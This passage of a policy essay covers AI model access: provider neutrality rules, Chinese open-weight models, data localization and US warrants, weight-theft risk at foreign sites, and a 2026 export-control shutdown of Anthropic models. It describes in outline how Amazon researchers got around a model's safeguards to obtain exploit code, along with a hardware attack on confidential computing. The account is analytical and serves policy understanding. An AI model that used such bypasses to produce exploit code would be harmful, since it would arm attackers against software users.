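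Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, similar to the rules that stop internet providers from favoring some websites. A company that sells access to its model could not unreasonably discriminate among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, or favor its own products. It could still charge more for better service and refuse customers who pose a fraud or security risk. They think this rule would have prevented the Windsurf cutoff. It may not have protected Cursor, since OpenAI's stated reason was an expected breach of its terms, and a provider could describe many commercial decisions that way.

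Some experts think competition makes such a rule unnecessary, because any provider that mistreats customers will lose them. Market shares do shift quickly. OpenAI had half of all spending on model APIs at the end of 2023, but by 2025 Anthropic led with 40%, followed by OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. Ramzanali and Rajan respond that each temporary leader can do lasting damage to the firms that depend on it. The risk to a small firm depends largely on how quickly it can switch providers.

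### Chinese models in American products

A firm that runs an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that the developer will cut it off. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere.

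Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot, and its use of that model became public only when an independent developer recognized it.

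The chairs say the firms' reasons are low cost, customization and performance close to that of the best American models. In an earlier letter to DoorDash, they also acknowledged that firms want alternatives to "a small number of proprietary model providers" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). In July, generating a million tokens cost $50 with Anthropic's Fable, $15 with Kimi K3 and $4.40 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The chief executive of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, said the company halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Smaller firms have switched too. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the startup Lindy dropped Anthropic's models entirely for DeepSeek's.

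The committees' main security objection concerns what Chinese developers may have trained into the weights. They are less worried about data being sent to China. Airbnb and DoorDash have no contracts with Chinese developers, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces that risk. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes one piece of evidence in the report, research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That is a serious concern for a product like Cursor, which writes code for other companies, but it matters less when a model is summarizing a complaint about a broken shower.

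The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China also fear dependence on Chinese models. In their committees' 2026 report, they compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. The chairs also note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

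The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can replace a model without physical work on cell towers, and a copy it has already downloaded would keep working despite a new license or a restriction from Beijing. The company would lose future versions, whereas Windsurf nearly lost the models it was already using. But the chairs are right that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a firm can rename a model and sell it inside another product.

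Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, told Smalley for *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) that companies will always ignore security to get lower upfront costs. Airbnb's use of American servers suggests that at least some companies consider security.

The chairs recommend an American program to develop open-weight models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product. A small software company with one federal customer might then have to find out which models its suppliers use. It would have few American replacements, since the best American open-weight model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

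### Switching between suppliers

A program called a router can make it much easier for a firm to change models. The firm's app sends the router every request in one standard format, along with the name of the model to use. The router translates the request into the format that the model's provider requires, attaches the right key, and translates the answer back. If the provider returns an error, the router can send the request to a fallback model. Some firms run their own router, while others use a service such as OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface.

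Customers of these services do switch models. Startmag reports that Chinese models processed 4.5% of the tokens that American companies used through OpenRouter in the first half of 2025, and over 30% every week after early February 2026. Gordon reports that the share was 57% in one week in July. But these customers had chosen a service designed for switching, so other firms probably move more slowly. The router is also one more supplier that can fail, raise its prices or read the requests.

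DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A firm with downloaded weights can choose when to start such a change, but the customer of a hosted model may have to meet someone else's deadline. The table includes the notice that DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells access to models, normally promises customers in its *Model Support Policy*.

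| Event | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ends its contract with Cursor | 76 days |
| Anthropic retires a public model | At least 60 days |
| DigitalOcean retires a model | 14 days |
| Anthropic restricts Windsurf | Less than a week |

Most of the work of switching models is testing. Instructions that suit one model may work poorly with another. If the nurse's app expects a dose as a plain number and the new model puts it in a sentence, the app may show nothing. The new model may refuse medical questions that the old one answered, or handle Hausa less well. A different tokenizer may also raise the bill.

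The company must also repeat any fine-tuning, which is easier if it kept the training examples. The app may search the national treatment guidelines with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A new embedding model will produce different numbers, so the company will have to process all the guidelines again.

Rare errors are the hardest to test for. Suppose the old model gets 1% of doses wrong and the new one 2%. On 500 test questions, the company should expect about five errors from the old model and ten from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, the expected errors rise to about 50 and 100, which is a clear enough difference, but someone qualified has to check the answers. For a five-person company, checking them could take longer than rewriting the software.

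The company can do much of this before it has to switch. It could keep a set of checked questions and run them on a second model whenever either model changes. It could also send 5% of ordinary requests to the second model all year. This would expose problems that the test questions miss and would add at most 5% to the token bill if the two models cost the same.

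## Where the model runs and whose law applies

The company behind the nurse's app can switch only to suppliers it can legally send patient records to. Many governments restrict where such records go, and providers have responded with services they call local. "Local" can refer to where the provider stores data, where the model runs, who operates the servers, or which country's courts can give the operator orders.

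### One hospital record, four arrangements

Suppose a hospital in Abu Dhabi wants a hosted model to summarize a patient's 40-page record before an operation.

| Arrangement | Where the provider stores the record | Where the model runs | Who operates the servers | Whose courts can command the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global service | United States | Wherever there is capacity | US company | US courts, and others where it does business |
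| Local storage | UAE | Wherever there is capacity | US company | US and UAE courts |
| Local storage and inference | UAE | UAE | US company | US and UAE courts |
| Local operator | UAE | UAE | UAE company | UAE courts, if it does little business elsewhere |

Under the global service, the record travels to the provider's servers, perhaps in Virginia, and a copy may stay there. Local storage keeps the saved copy in Abu Dhabi, so the hospital describes the record as stored in the UAE. But the text may still cross the border to reach the model every time a surgeon asks a question about the record.

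Local inference closes most, but not all, of this gap. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* promises that the chips running the model will be in the chosen region, but allows other computing, such as extracting text from an uploaded PDF, to happen elsewhere. If the hospital uploads the record as a PDF, all 40 pages could leave the country before the text reaches the model in the UAE. The hospital could avoid this by extracting the text itself.

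In the local-operator arrangement, a UAE company runs either an open-weight model or a closed one under license. Of the four arrangements, only this one might put the record beyond the reach of US courts.

### What the laws require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets companies send personal data outside Europe, either to countries whose protections the European Commission considers adequate or elsewhere under safeguards such as standard contract terms. For health data, however, the French privacy regulator, Cnil, recommends hosting on systems that aren't subject to non-European law, according to a hearing record of the French National Assembly. A data center in Marseille run by an American company would not meet that standard.

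India's strictest data storage rule covers payments. Since 2018, the central bank has required companies to store payment data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must delete the foreign copy and bring the data back within a day. The looser 2023 data protection act lets companies send personal data abroad, except to countries the government names.

The UAE's 2019 law on health data is the strictest of these for the Abu Dhabi hospital. It bars health providers from storing, processing or transferring patients' data outside the country unless a ministerial exception applies. Inference is a form of processing, so without an exception the hospital needs a model that runs in the UAE.

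### What providers offer in response

Cloud companies usually sell inference at three geographic scales. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists a global service, a zone covering the EU or the United States, and up to 27 single regions. OpenAI offers fewer choices for ChatGPT. It stores business customers' data in ten regions, none in Africa or Latin America, but guarantees local inference in only three: Europe, the United States and the UAE.

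The surcharge for processing data locally is small. OpenAI charges API customers 10% more for regional processing with models released since March 5, 2026. Using GPT-6.1 Sol to turn a 25,000-token patient record into a 1,000-token summary would normally cost 6 cents, and the surcharge would add 0.6 cents. A hospital that needed 100,000 such summaries a year would pay an extra $600.

A bigger problem is that providers don't offer every model in every region. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, customers who use its own API can keep inference in the United States, also for 10% more, or let it run anywhere. Their stored data stays in the United States either way, so neither option lets a hospital in Abu Dhabi keep its data in the country. Cloud partners offer other regions, but Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* names none in Africa, Latin America or the Middle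 East.

The table gives the smallest area within which Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, will keep a request to each of three Claude models. It is based on AWS's list *Regional availability by models*.

| Customer's AWS region | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | EU | EU | No limit |
| Mumbai | Mumbai | No limit | No limit |
| UAE | No limit | No limit | No limit |
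| Cape Town | No limit | No limit | No limit |

An Indian customer with strict requirements can therefore use Opus 5 but not its successor, and a European customer with the same requirements can't use Fable 5.1. Amazon's Nova Pro, a less capable model, can run entirely within the UAE. It is also available in the separate "sovereign" region that AWS built in Germany, but Opus 5.5 isn't available there.

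OpenAI's service in the UAE also lags. It began with only GPT-5.2, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*. By late 2026, it had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, while customers elsewhere were using GPT-6 models. It lacked image generation and some newer features. The cause might be caution about the weights or a shortage of local chips.

### Snowden and two failed agreements

European distrust of American servers long predates ChatGPT. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about PRISM, a program through which the US National Security Agency obtained foreigners' communications from American internet companies. Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary at the time, recalls the commercial damage in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. Early reports wrongly claimed that the agency was tapping directly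 into the companies' central servers. President Obama then reassured Americans that the program didn't apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Angela Merkel called for a "European internet", and customers began looking for European providers and data centers.

Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States and took the matter to court. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, an arrangement that allowed companies to make such transfers, partly because Europeans had no legal remedy against American surveillance. The court struck down its replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020, finding that US surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans still lacked an effective remedy.

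More than 5,000 companies had signed up to Privacy Shield and had to find another legal basis for their transfers. A third arrangement took effect in 2023, and Kerry notes that the court is reviewing that one too. This legal uncertainty is a practical reason to run inference in Europe, even for those who think the surveillance risk is slight. If the court strikes down the third arrangement, a Paris hospital that sends its records to Virginia will immediately have a bigger legal problem than one that keeps them in Frankfurt.

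### How a US warrant reaches a server abroad

In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails, which the company kept in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal in 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress changed the law while the Supreme Court was considering the case, requiring technology companies to produce data in their possession, custody or control, wherever it is. The court then dismissed the case as moot.

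The new law was the CLOUD Act of March 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication of White Paper on the CLOUD Act* maintained that the act only restored earlier practice and gave investigators no new authority. Either way, a foreign data center offers little protection if the company that controls it is American. Prosecutors who want the patient's record can serve a warrant on the company in the United States. Its staff can then copy the file from Abu Dhabi over the network, and nobody has to enter the building or ask a UAE judge.

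The legal scholars Swire and Daskal, responding to European concerns, describe several limits on this power. It applies only to companies subject to US jurisdiction. To get the content of messages, investigators need a judge to find probable cause that a specific crime occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The company can also challenge the order, for instance because it conflicts with another country's law. For a European company, that law could be Article 48 of the GDPR, under which an international agreement can provide a lawful basis for transferring the data.

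A provider also can't hand over text it has deleted, and some customers can arrange for their text to be deleted as soon as the provider has produced an answer. For a hospital worried about American warrants, immediate deletion could matter more than where the provider stores its data.

On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee questioned Anton Carniaux, legal director of Microsoft France. heise online's *Not sovereign* says the hearing concerned data that Microsoft holds for a central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls. A senator asked whether Carniaux could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he could not, but that he added that Microsoft resists unfounded requests and that no European company had been affected. ActuIA's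 *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes Microsoft's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

The testimony described a law that was already seven years old, so it shouldn't have surprised the senators. It still mattered politically because Microsoft had been selling services it called sovereign. If no European company had in fact been affected, the risk to an ordinary town hall was probably small, but a government also has to plan for a serious dispute with Washington. France has since begun moving its national health data platform away from Microsoft. Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* reports that a parliamentary inquiry called the platform a failure on every count.

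Microsoft's sovereign cloud promises European staff and encryption that customers control, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. If only the hospital has the key, Microsoft can hand over only encrypted text in response to a warrant. This works well for stored records, but a model can't summarize an encrypted record without methods for computing directly on encrypted text, which are much slower. Without those methods, the operator's machines must hold a readable copy during inference, at least briefly.

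### Local inference puts the weights abroad

The safety case for hosted access depends on the developer keeping the weights somewhere secure. But to run a model in Abu Dhabi, a provider has to put a complete copy of its weights there. When the UAE requires local processing of health records, it is in effect asking foreign developers to bring their weights into the country. A requirement only to store records locally doesn't create this problem, because the records can be stored in Abu Dhabi while the weights stay in Virginia.

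Each new site is another place from which someone could steal the weights, and one theft is enough to lose control of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each site has a 1% chance of a successful theft each year, independent of the others. With three sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 3%. With 27, it is about 24%. In practice, some sites would be less secure than others, and a determined thief would look for the weakest.

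A guarded site has fences, cameras, searches at the door and rules against working on a server alone. These measures stop burglars and make it harder for a single employee to carry out a disk, but they don't stop the host country's police or army, who can enter with or without a court order.

Under operator control, the developer or a trusted cloud company employs the people who run the servers, while local partners and customers get only the API. This prevents a local partner from quietly copying the weights, but the host government can still pressure employees who live there. Operator control also makes the hospital's legal problem worse, because an American operator that controls the servers is still subject to American warrants. A UAE operator would solve that problem, but the developer would have to trust that company with the weights, or at least with the machines that run them.

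### Encrypted hardware

Encrypted hardware could reduce the need for that trust. Engineers call the technique confidential computing, and for weights it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the server in Abu Dhabi, but keeps the key.
2. When the server starts, its processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software on it. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
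3. The developer's computers check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the approved software.
4. If both are correct, they send the key, and the server decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that its administrators can't read.

If an administrator installs a program to copy the weights, the fingerprint changes and the developer's computers withhold the decryption key. Someone who steals the disks gets only encrypted weights.

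The hospital could make the same check before sending the patient's record, to confirm that the server was running software that doesn't let the operator read or keep the text. This is the best technical answer to the CLOUD Act problem, because an American operator served with a warrant could not simply look up the record. But the software would also prevent the operator from reading requests to check for misuse, which is one of the main reasons for hosting a model. Automatic filters could run inside the protected area and report only suspicious requests, though the hospital would then have to trust the filters.

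Encrypted hardware is weakest against someone with physical access to the server and plenty of time. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They tapped the connection between a server's processor and its memory with equipment that cost under $1,000, and extracted keys that let them forge the signed fingerprints. A cleaner with ten minutes alone in the server room probably couldn't do this, but a government that controls the building could give specialists as long as they needed.

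### What RAND's security levels would require

The 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues grades defenses on five levels, according to the attackers they can withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against crime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 as protection against a state's hackers when the system is a priority target. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, defines those hackers as attackers who may have expertise years ahead of anything public.

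Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, running programs to detect disloyal employees, and using confidential computing. For the highest security level, they add physical limits on how much data can leave the machines, isolated networks for research, and new hardware that would hold the weights and allow only inference.

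Localization conflicts with the first of these recommendations because it increases the number of systems that hold the weights. A government that wants to steal a model hosted on its own territory also has advantages that a foreign hacker lacks, such as control of the building, the electricity and the legal status of the staff. A site abroad would therefore need stronger defenses than one at home to be equally safe.

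A site that does only inference has one security advantage, though, because nobody there needs to examine or change the weights. Researchers at a developer's headquarters do, and *Security* notes that weights sometimes still end up on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An inference site can receive encrypted weights and send out only answers. Weights could conceivably be harder to steal from a well-built site in Abu Dhabi than from a careless laboratory in California.

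None of this amounts to level 5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level in the United States, which implies that companies have not yet reached it. A developer that places its best model abroad today accepts some risk that the host government will take it.

The developer can reduce its potential losses from theft by placing older models abroad. Open models now match closed ones within months. After that, stealing the closed model gives a government few dangerous abilities that it couldn't get by downloading an open one, although it might still learn something about how the developer builds models. The choice of models in Mumbai and the UAE looks roughly like this policy, whether or not the companies intended it. The Abu Dhabi hospital would wait some months for each new model, but the delay matters little for summarizing records.

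### What a small country gets for its money

Localization improves privacy in some ways. Local regulators can inspect the site, fewer copies of the record cross borders, and a foreign court ruling is less likely to disrupt the service. But localization protects much less against American warrants unless the operator changes too. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a similar finding by Stanford researchers that products sold as sovereign often give countries more say over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. A local server also doesn't guarantee continued service, since an American operator can shut it down if the US government orders it to.

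Keeping data in the user's country can reduce privacy as well, because it makes the data easier for local police to obtain. This could help them investigate a fraud, but it could also expose a journalist's sources.

Police outside the United States have a legitimate complaint about the current system. Swire and Daskal explain that US law generally forbids American providers to give the content of communications to a foreign government, even when the suspect, the victim and the crime are all in that government's country. Kenyan detectives who believe that a Nairobi fraudster planned a crime in conversations with an American chatbot would have to ask the US government for help under a treaty, a process widely considered too slow. Swire and Daskal also cite a 2018 European Commission assessment that more than half of criminal investigations involved a cross-border request for electronic evidence.

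Moving the conversations to a server in Nairobi might not solve this, since the American company would still face the American prohibition. The other half of the CLOUD Act offers a more direct remedy, letting the United States sign agreements under which foreign police can send their orders straight to American providers. Britain and Australia have such agreements. For a country that qualifies, an agreement costs far less than a data center. But qualifying requires meeting standards on privacy, civil liberties and the rule of law, which excludes some of the governments that complain most about access.

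Small countries also pay more per user for local inference. Suppose a country of two million people has 10,000 nurses who each ask ten questions a day. At the GPT-4.1 mini prices used earlier, their tokens would cost about $25,000 a year over a shared API. If the law required the model to run inside the country, the health ministry would want at least two sets of machines in case one failed. At the earlier illustrative price of $15,000 a month each, two sets would cost $360,000 a year, about 14 times as much. Sharing the machines with other customers could bring the cost down, but a country that small has fewer potential customers than India does.

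Localization can also make a service less reliable. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the UAE, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that AWS divides each region into separate sites that back one another up, and the attacks disabled two of the UAE's three. Banks, payment companies and the delivery service Careem had outages. AWS told customers to restore their systems in Europe, the United States or Asia. Customers whose data legally had to stay in the country had to wait for repairs.

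Christian suggests that governments may have to allow backups abroad. Estonia already keeps copies of important state records in a data center in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives the site protections similar to an embassy's. Neighboring countries could also agree to treat one another's data centers as local, much as EU members do, and share the cost of a large, well-used site.

A government could apply strict rules only to the data that needs them. A hospital record with a name and diagnoses may justify paying for local inference and accepting an older model. Removing the patient's name, as Penda's software does, reduces the risk at almost no cost, although a rare disease in a small town can still identify someone. The nurse's question about the dose for an 11-kilogram child identifies nobody, so a law that kept it in the country would raise the clinic's costs without protecting the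 child.

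## How access is revoked

The hospital in Abu Dhabi can lose access to its model if the provider withdraws the service, either by its own choice or because its government orders it to. The hospital may also never be offered the newest model.

If a hospital loses API access, its options depend on who made the decision. If the provider withdrew it, the hospital may have a contract to enforce, and another company will probably want its business. A contract is little help against a government order, which may also cover the other companies. A court cannot restore access that a hospital never had.

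The cutoffs of Windsurf and Cursor were commercial decisions. In June 2026, the US government used export law to cut off an AI model for the first time, and Anthropic's newest public model was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks.

### Recognizing whom to cut off

A provider can close an account in seconds by marking its API key as invalid, so that the customer's next request returns an error. Excluding a whole country or group of people is harder because the provider first has to work out who belongs to it.

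| Method | What the provider checks | Who gets through | Who loses access needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional blocking | Internet address, phone number, billing country | People who disguise their location | Travelers from supported countries |
| Ownership rule | Who owns the customer's company | Owners hidden behind other companies | Subsidiaries that pose no risk |
| Identity check | Passports or company records | People who buy a verified account | People without the right documents |
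| Licensing | Whether a government has approved the customer | Approved customers who pass access on | Harmless customers still waiting for approval |

OpenAI began blocking API requests from China and other unsupported places in July 2024. Chinese companies could get around regional blocks by using subsidiaries abroad, so in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't support, such as China. A Singapore firm 60% owned by a company in Beijing, for example, would lose access to Claude even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such firms to share data with the authorities, and that the firms could use Claude to improve rival models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of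 dollars.

A cutoff can also begin with a government that is neither the provider's nor the customer's. In July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts a few days later, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned the company. Nayara, which has about 8% of India's refining capacity, went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the accounts about a week after suspending them. No AI model was involved, but a hospital that depends on a global provider also has to consider the laws of every place where that provider does business.

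### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected defenders in Project Glasswing could use it.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government.

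At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to access either model, inside or outside the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts the deadline at 90 minutes. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

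David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the clearest account of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts with Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. The letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

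Anthropic disputed both the danger and the procedure. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally. According to the company, the bypass revealed minor flaws that were already known, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic also doubted that any developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak, and argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow bypass justified a recall.

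Anthropic later tested eight other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order denied China an ability that a Chinese company was already supplying.

These tests have an obvious weakness, since Anthropic ran them to defend its own product. In IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called more generally for independent testing instead of companies' blog posts. The government's public case was weaker still, because it published no evidence. It might have feared that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, a reasonable concern with a model this good at hacking.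 But that concern would also apply to other companies' models with similar abilities, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

Politics may also have played a part. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove that the order was a punishment, but they made the official explanation harder for foreign customers to trust.

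### The conditions of return

On June 26, Lutnick wrote again to allow certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter also cleared those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. A German engineer at an approved company in Ohio could therefore use Mythos 5, but a German hospital could not. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place.

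The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

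Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding, so a programmer in Nairobi who got Fable back on July 1 got a slightly less useful version.

The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

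1. How much ability the jailbreak adds beyond what other tools already offer.
2. How many kinds of attack it works for.
3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two criteria. A shared scale could make the next shutdown easier to predict, but only if the government agrees to use it. The companies writing the scale also have an interest in keeping the threshold high.

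### How a rule about foreigners became a global outage

If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled design for chipmaking equipment to a visiting colleague from India, US law can treat this as an export to India, even though the design never leaves Texas. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It counts as an export to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US green card holders don't count as foreign.

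The rule is workable for a factory that knows its engineers and can lock up the design, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot. Blocking every foreign internet address would still leave a French student in Chicago with access, and it would cut off an American on holiday in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. If it had asked 50 million foreign users to declare their citizenship and 1% had lied, it would have made 500,000 unlicensed exports.

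API access makes the problem worse because Anthropic often doesn't know who is using the model. The company behind the nurse's app might be American, with American owners and a US bank account, while its nurses are Kenyan. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that businesses could face the same problem with their own staff. A sales tool that sends requests to Fable in the background could unintentionally give a foreign employee access. The law firm advised companies to search their software for such connections, including automatic fallbacks.

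The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban covering Anthropic's foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that this was an attempt to comply with the order. If the company does collect this information, the next order could cut off only foreigners. That would be better for Americans but probably worse for everyone else, because Washington would have less of a domestic reason to settle quickly than it did in June, when American businesses lost Fable too.

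### Whether use of a model is an export

The government imposed the controls with an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license. Such letters take effect immediately, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This was the first such letter to cover all foreigners worldwide.

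It is doubtful that the law allowed it. Commerce had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, concluding that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that companies had relied on these opinions for years and that the opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many members thought Commerce did not already have this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that already exists.

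Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to Fable with ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer translates it into object code that it can run. Giving a foreigner object code in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Someone who asks Fable a question receives much less, because the weights and code never leave Anthropic's servers.

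The government could argue that access does transfer technology, because a foreign laboratory could distill the model. But people can also extract technology from object code, which the law exempts anyway. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but it would support a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on harmless requests, such as asking Fable to translate a menu.

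The order was also broader than the letter's stated grounds. One of the two provisions cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order covered Canadians and Japanese as well as Russians.

No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that the company dropped the case once access returned. A future administration could therefore send the same letter again, and a foreign customer would have to wait for an American court to rule on it.

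### Access that foreigners never had

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the first members of Project Glasswing, none of which were companies or governments from outside the United States. Anthropic then told the US government that it planned to admit more members. The government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Foreign diplomats complained to Kerry about their countries' exclusion even before the June order.

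The program grew, and about 200 firms had access by early June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). But a few American firms had already had about two months to repair their software with the best available tool. A bank in Jakarta had no contract to enforce or order to challenge.

OpenAI similarly restricted access to GPT-5.6. On June 26, the company announced that, at the government's request, it would release the model only to a small group of partners at first. It told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process wasn't ideal. GPT-5.6 models later reached ordinary customers.

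The government had no formal power to demand this delay. An executive order of June 2 had invited developers to let officials examine certain models for up to 30 days before release, but expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. HSF Kramer doubts that such a review is really voluntary when the alternative may be sudden export controls. Anthropic had already given officials an early look at its model and still received the letter. A developer that has seen this will probably accept a delay, and its foreign customers may never know who asked for it.

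Informal limits on access can also remain after formal controls end. On June 30, the controls were no longer in force, but Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations. It was still coordinating with the government about Glasswing's other partners, including the foreign ones.

Leicht expects delays of at least two months to become normal for countries outside the United States. How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. By Raschka's measure, the latest open model caught up in about two months, so a foreign firm that waited that long for a hosted model could download an equivalent open one instead. For general office work, such a delay removes most of the advantage of hosted access over open weights. In cybersecurity, where open models are further behind, delayed access would still be useful, but attackers might by then have had other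 ways to get the same ability.

### Foreign reactions and the cost to the exporter

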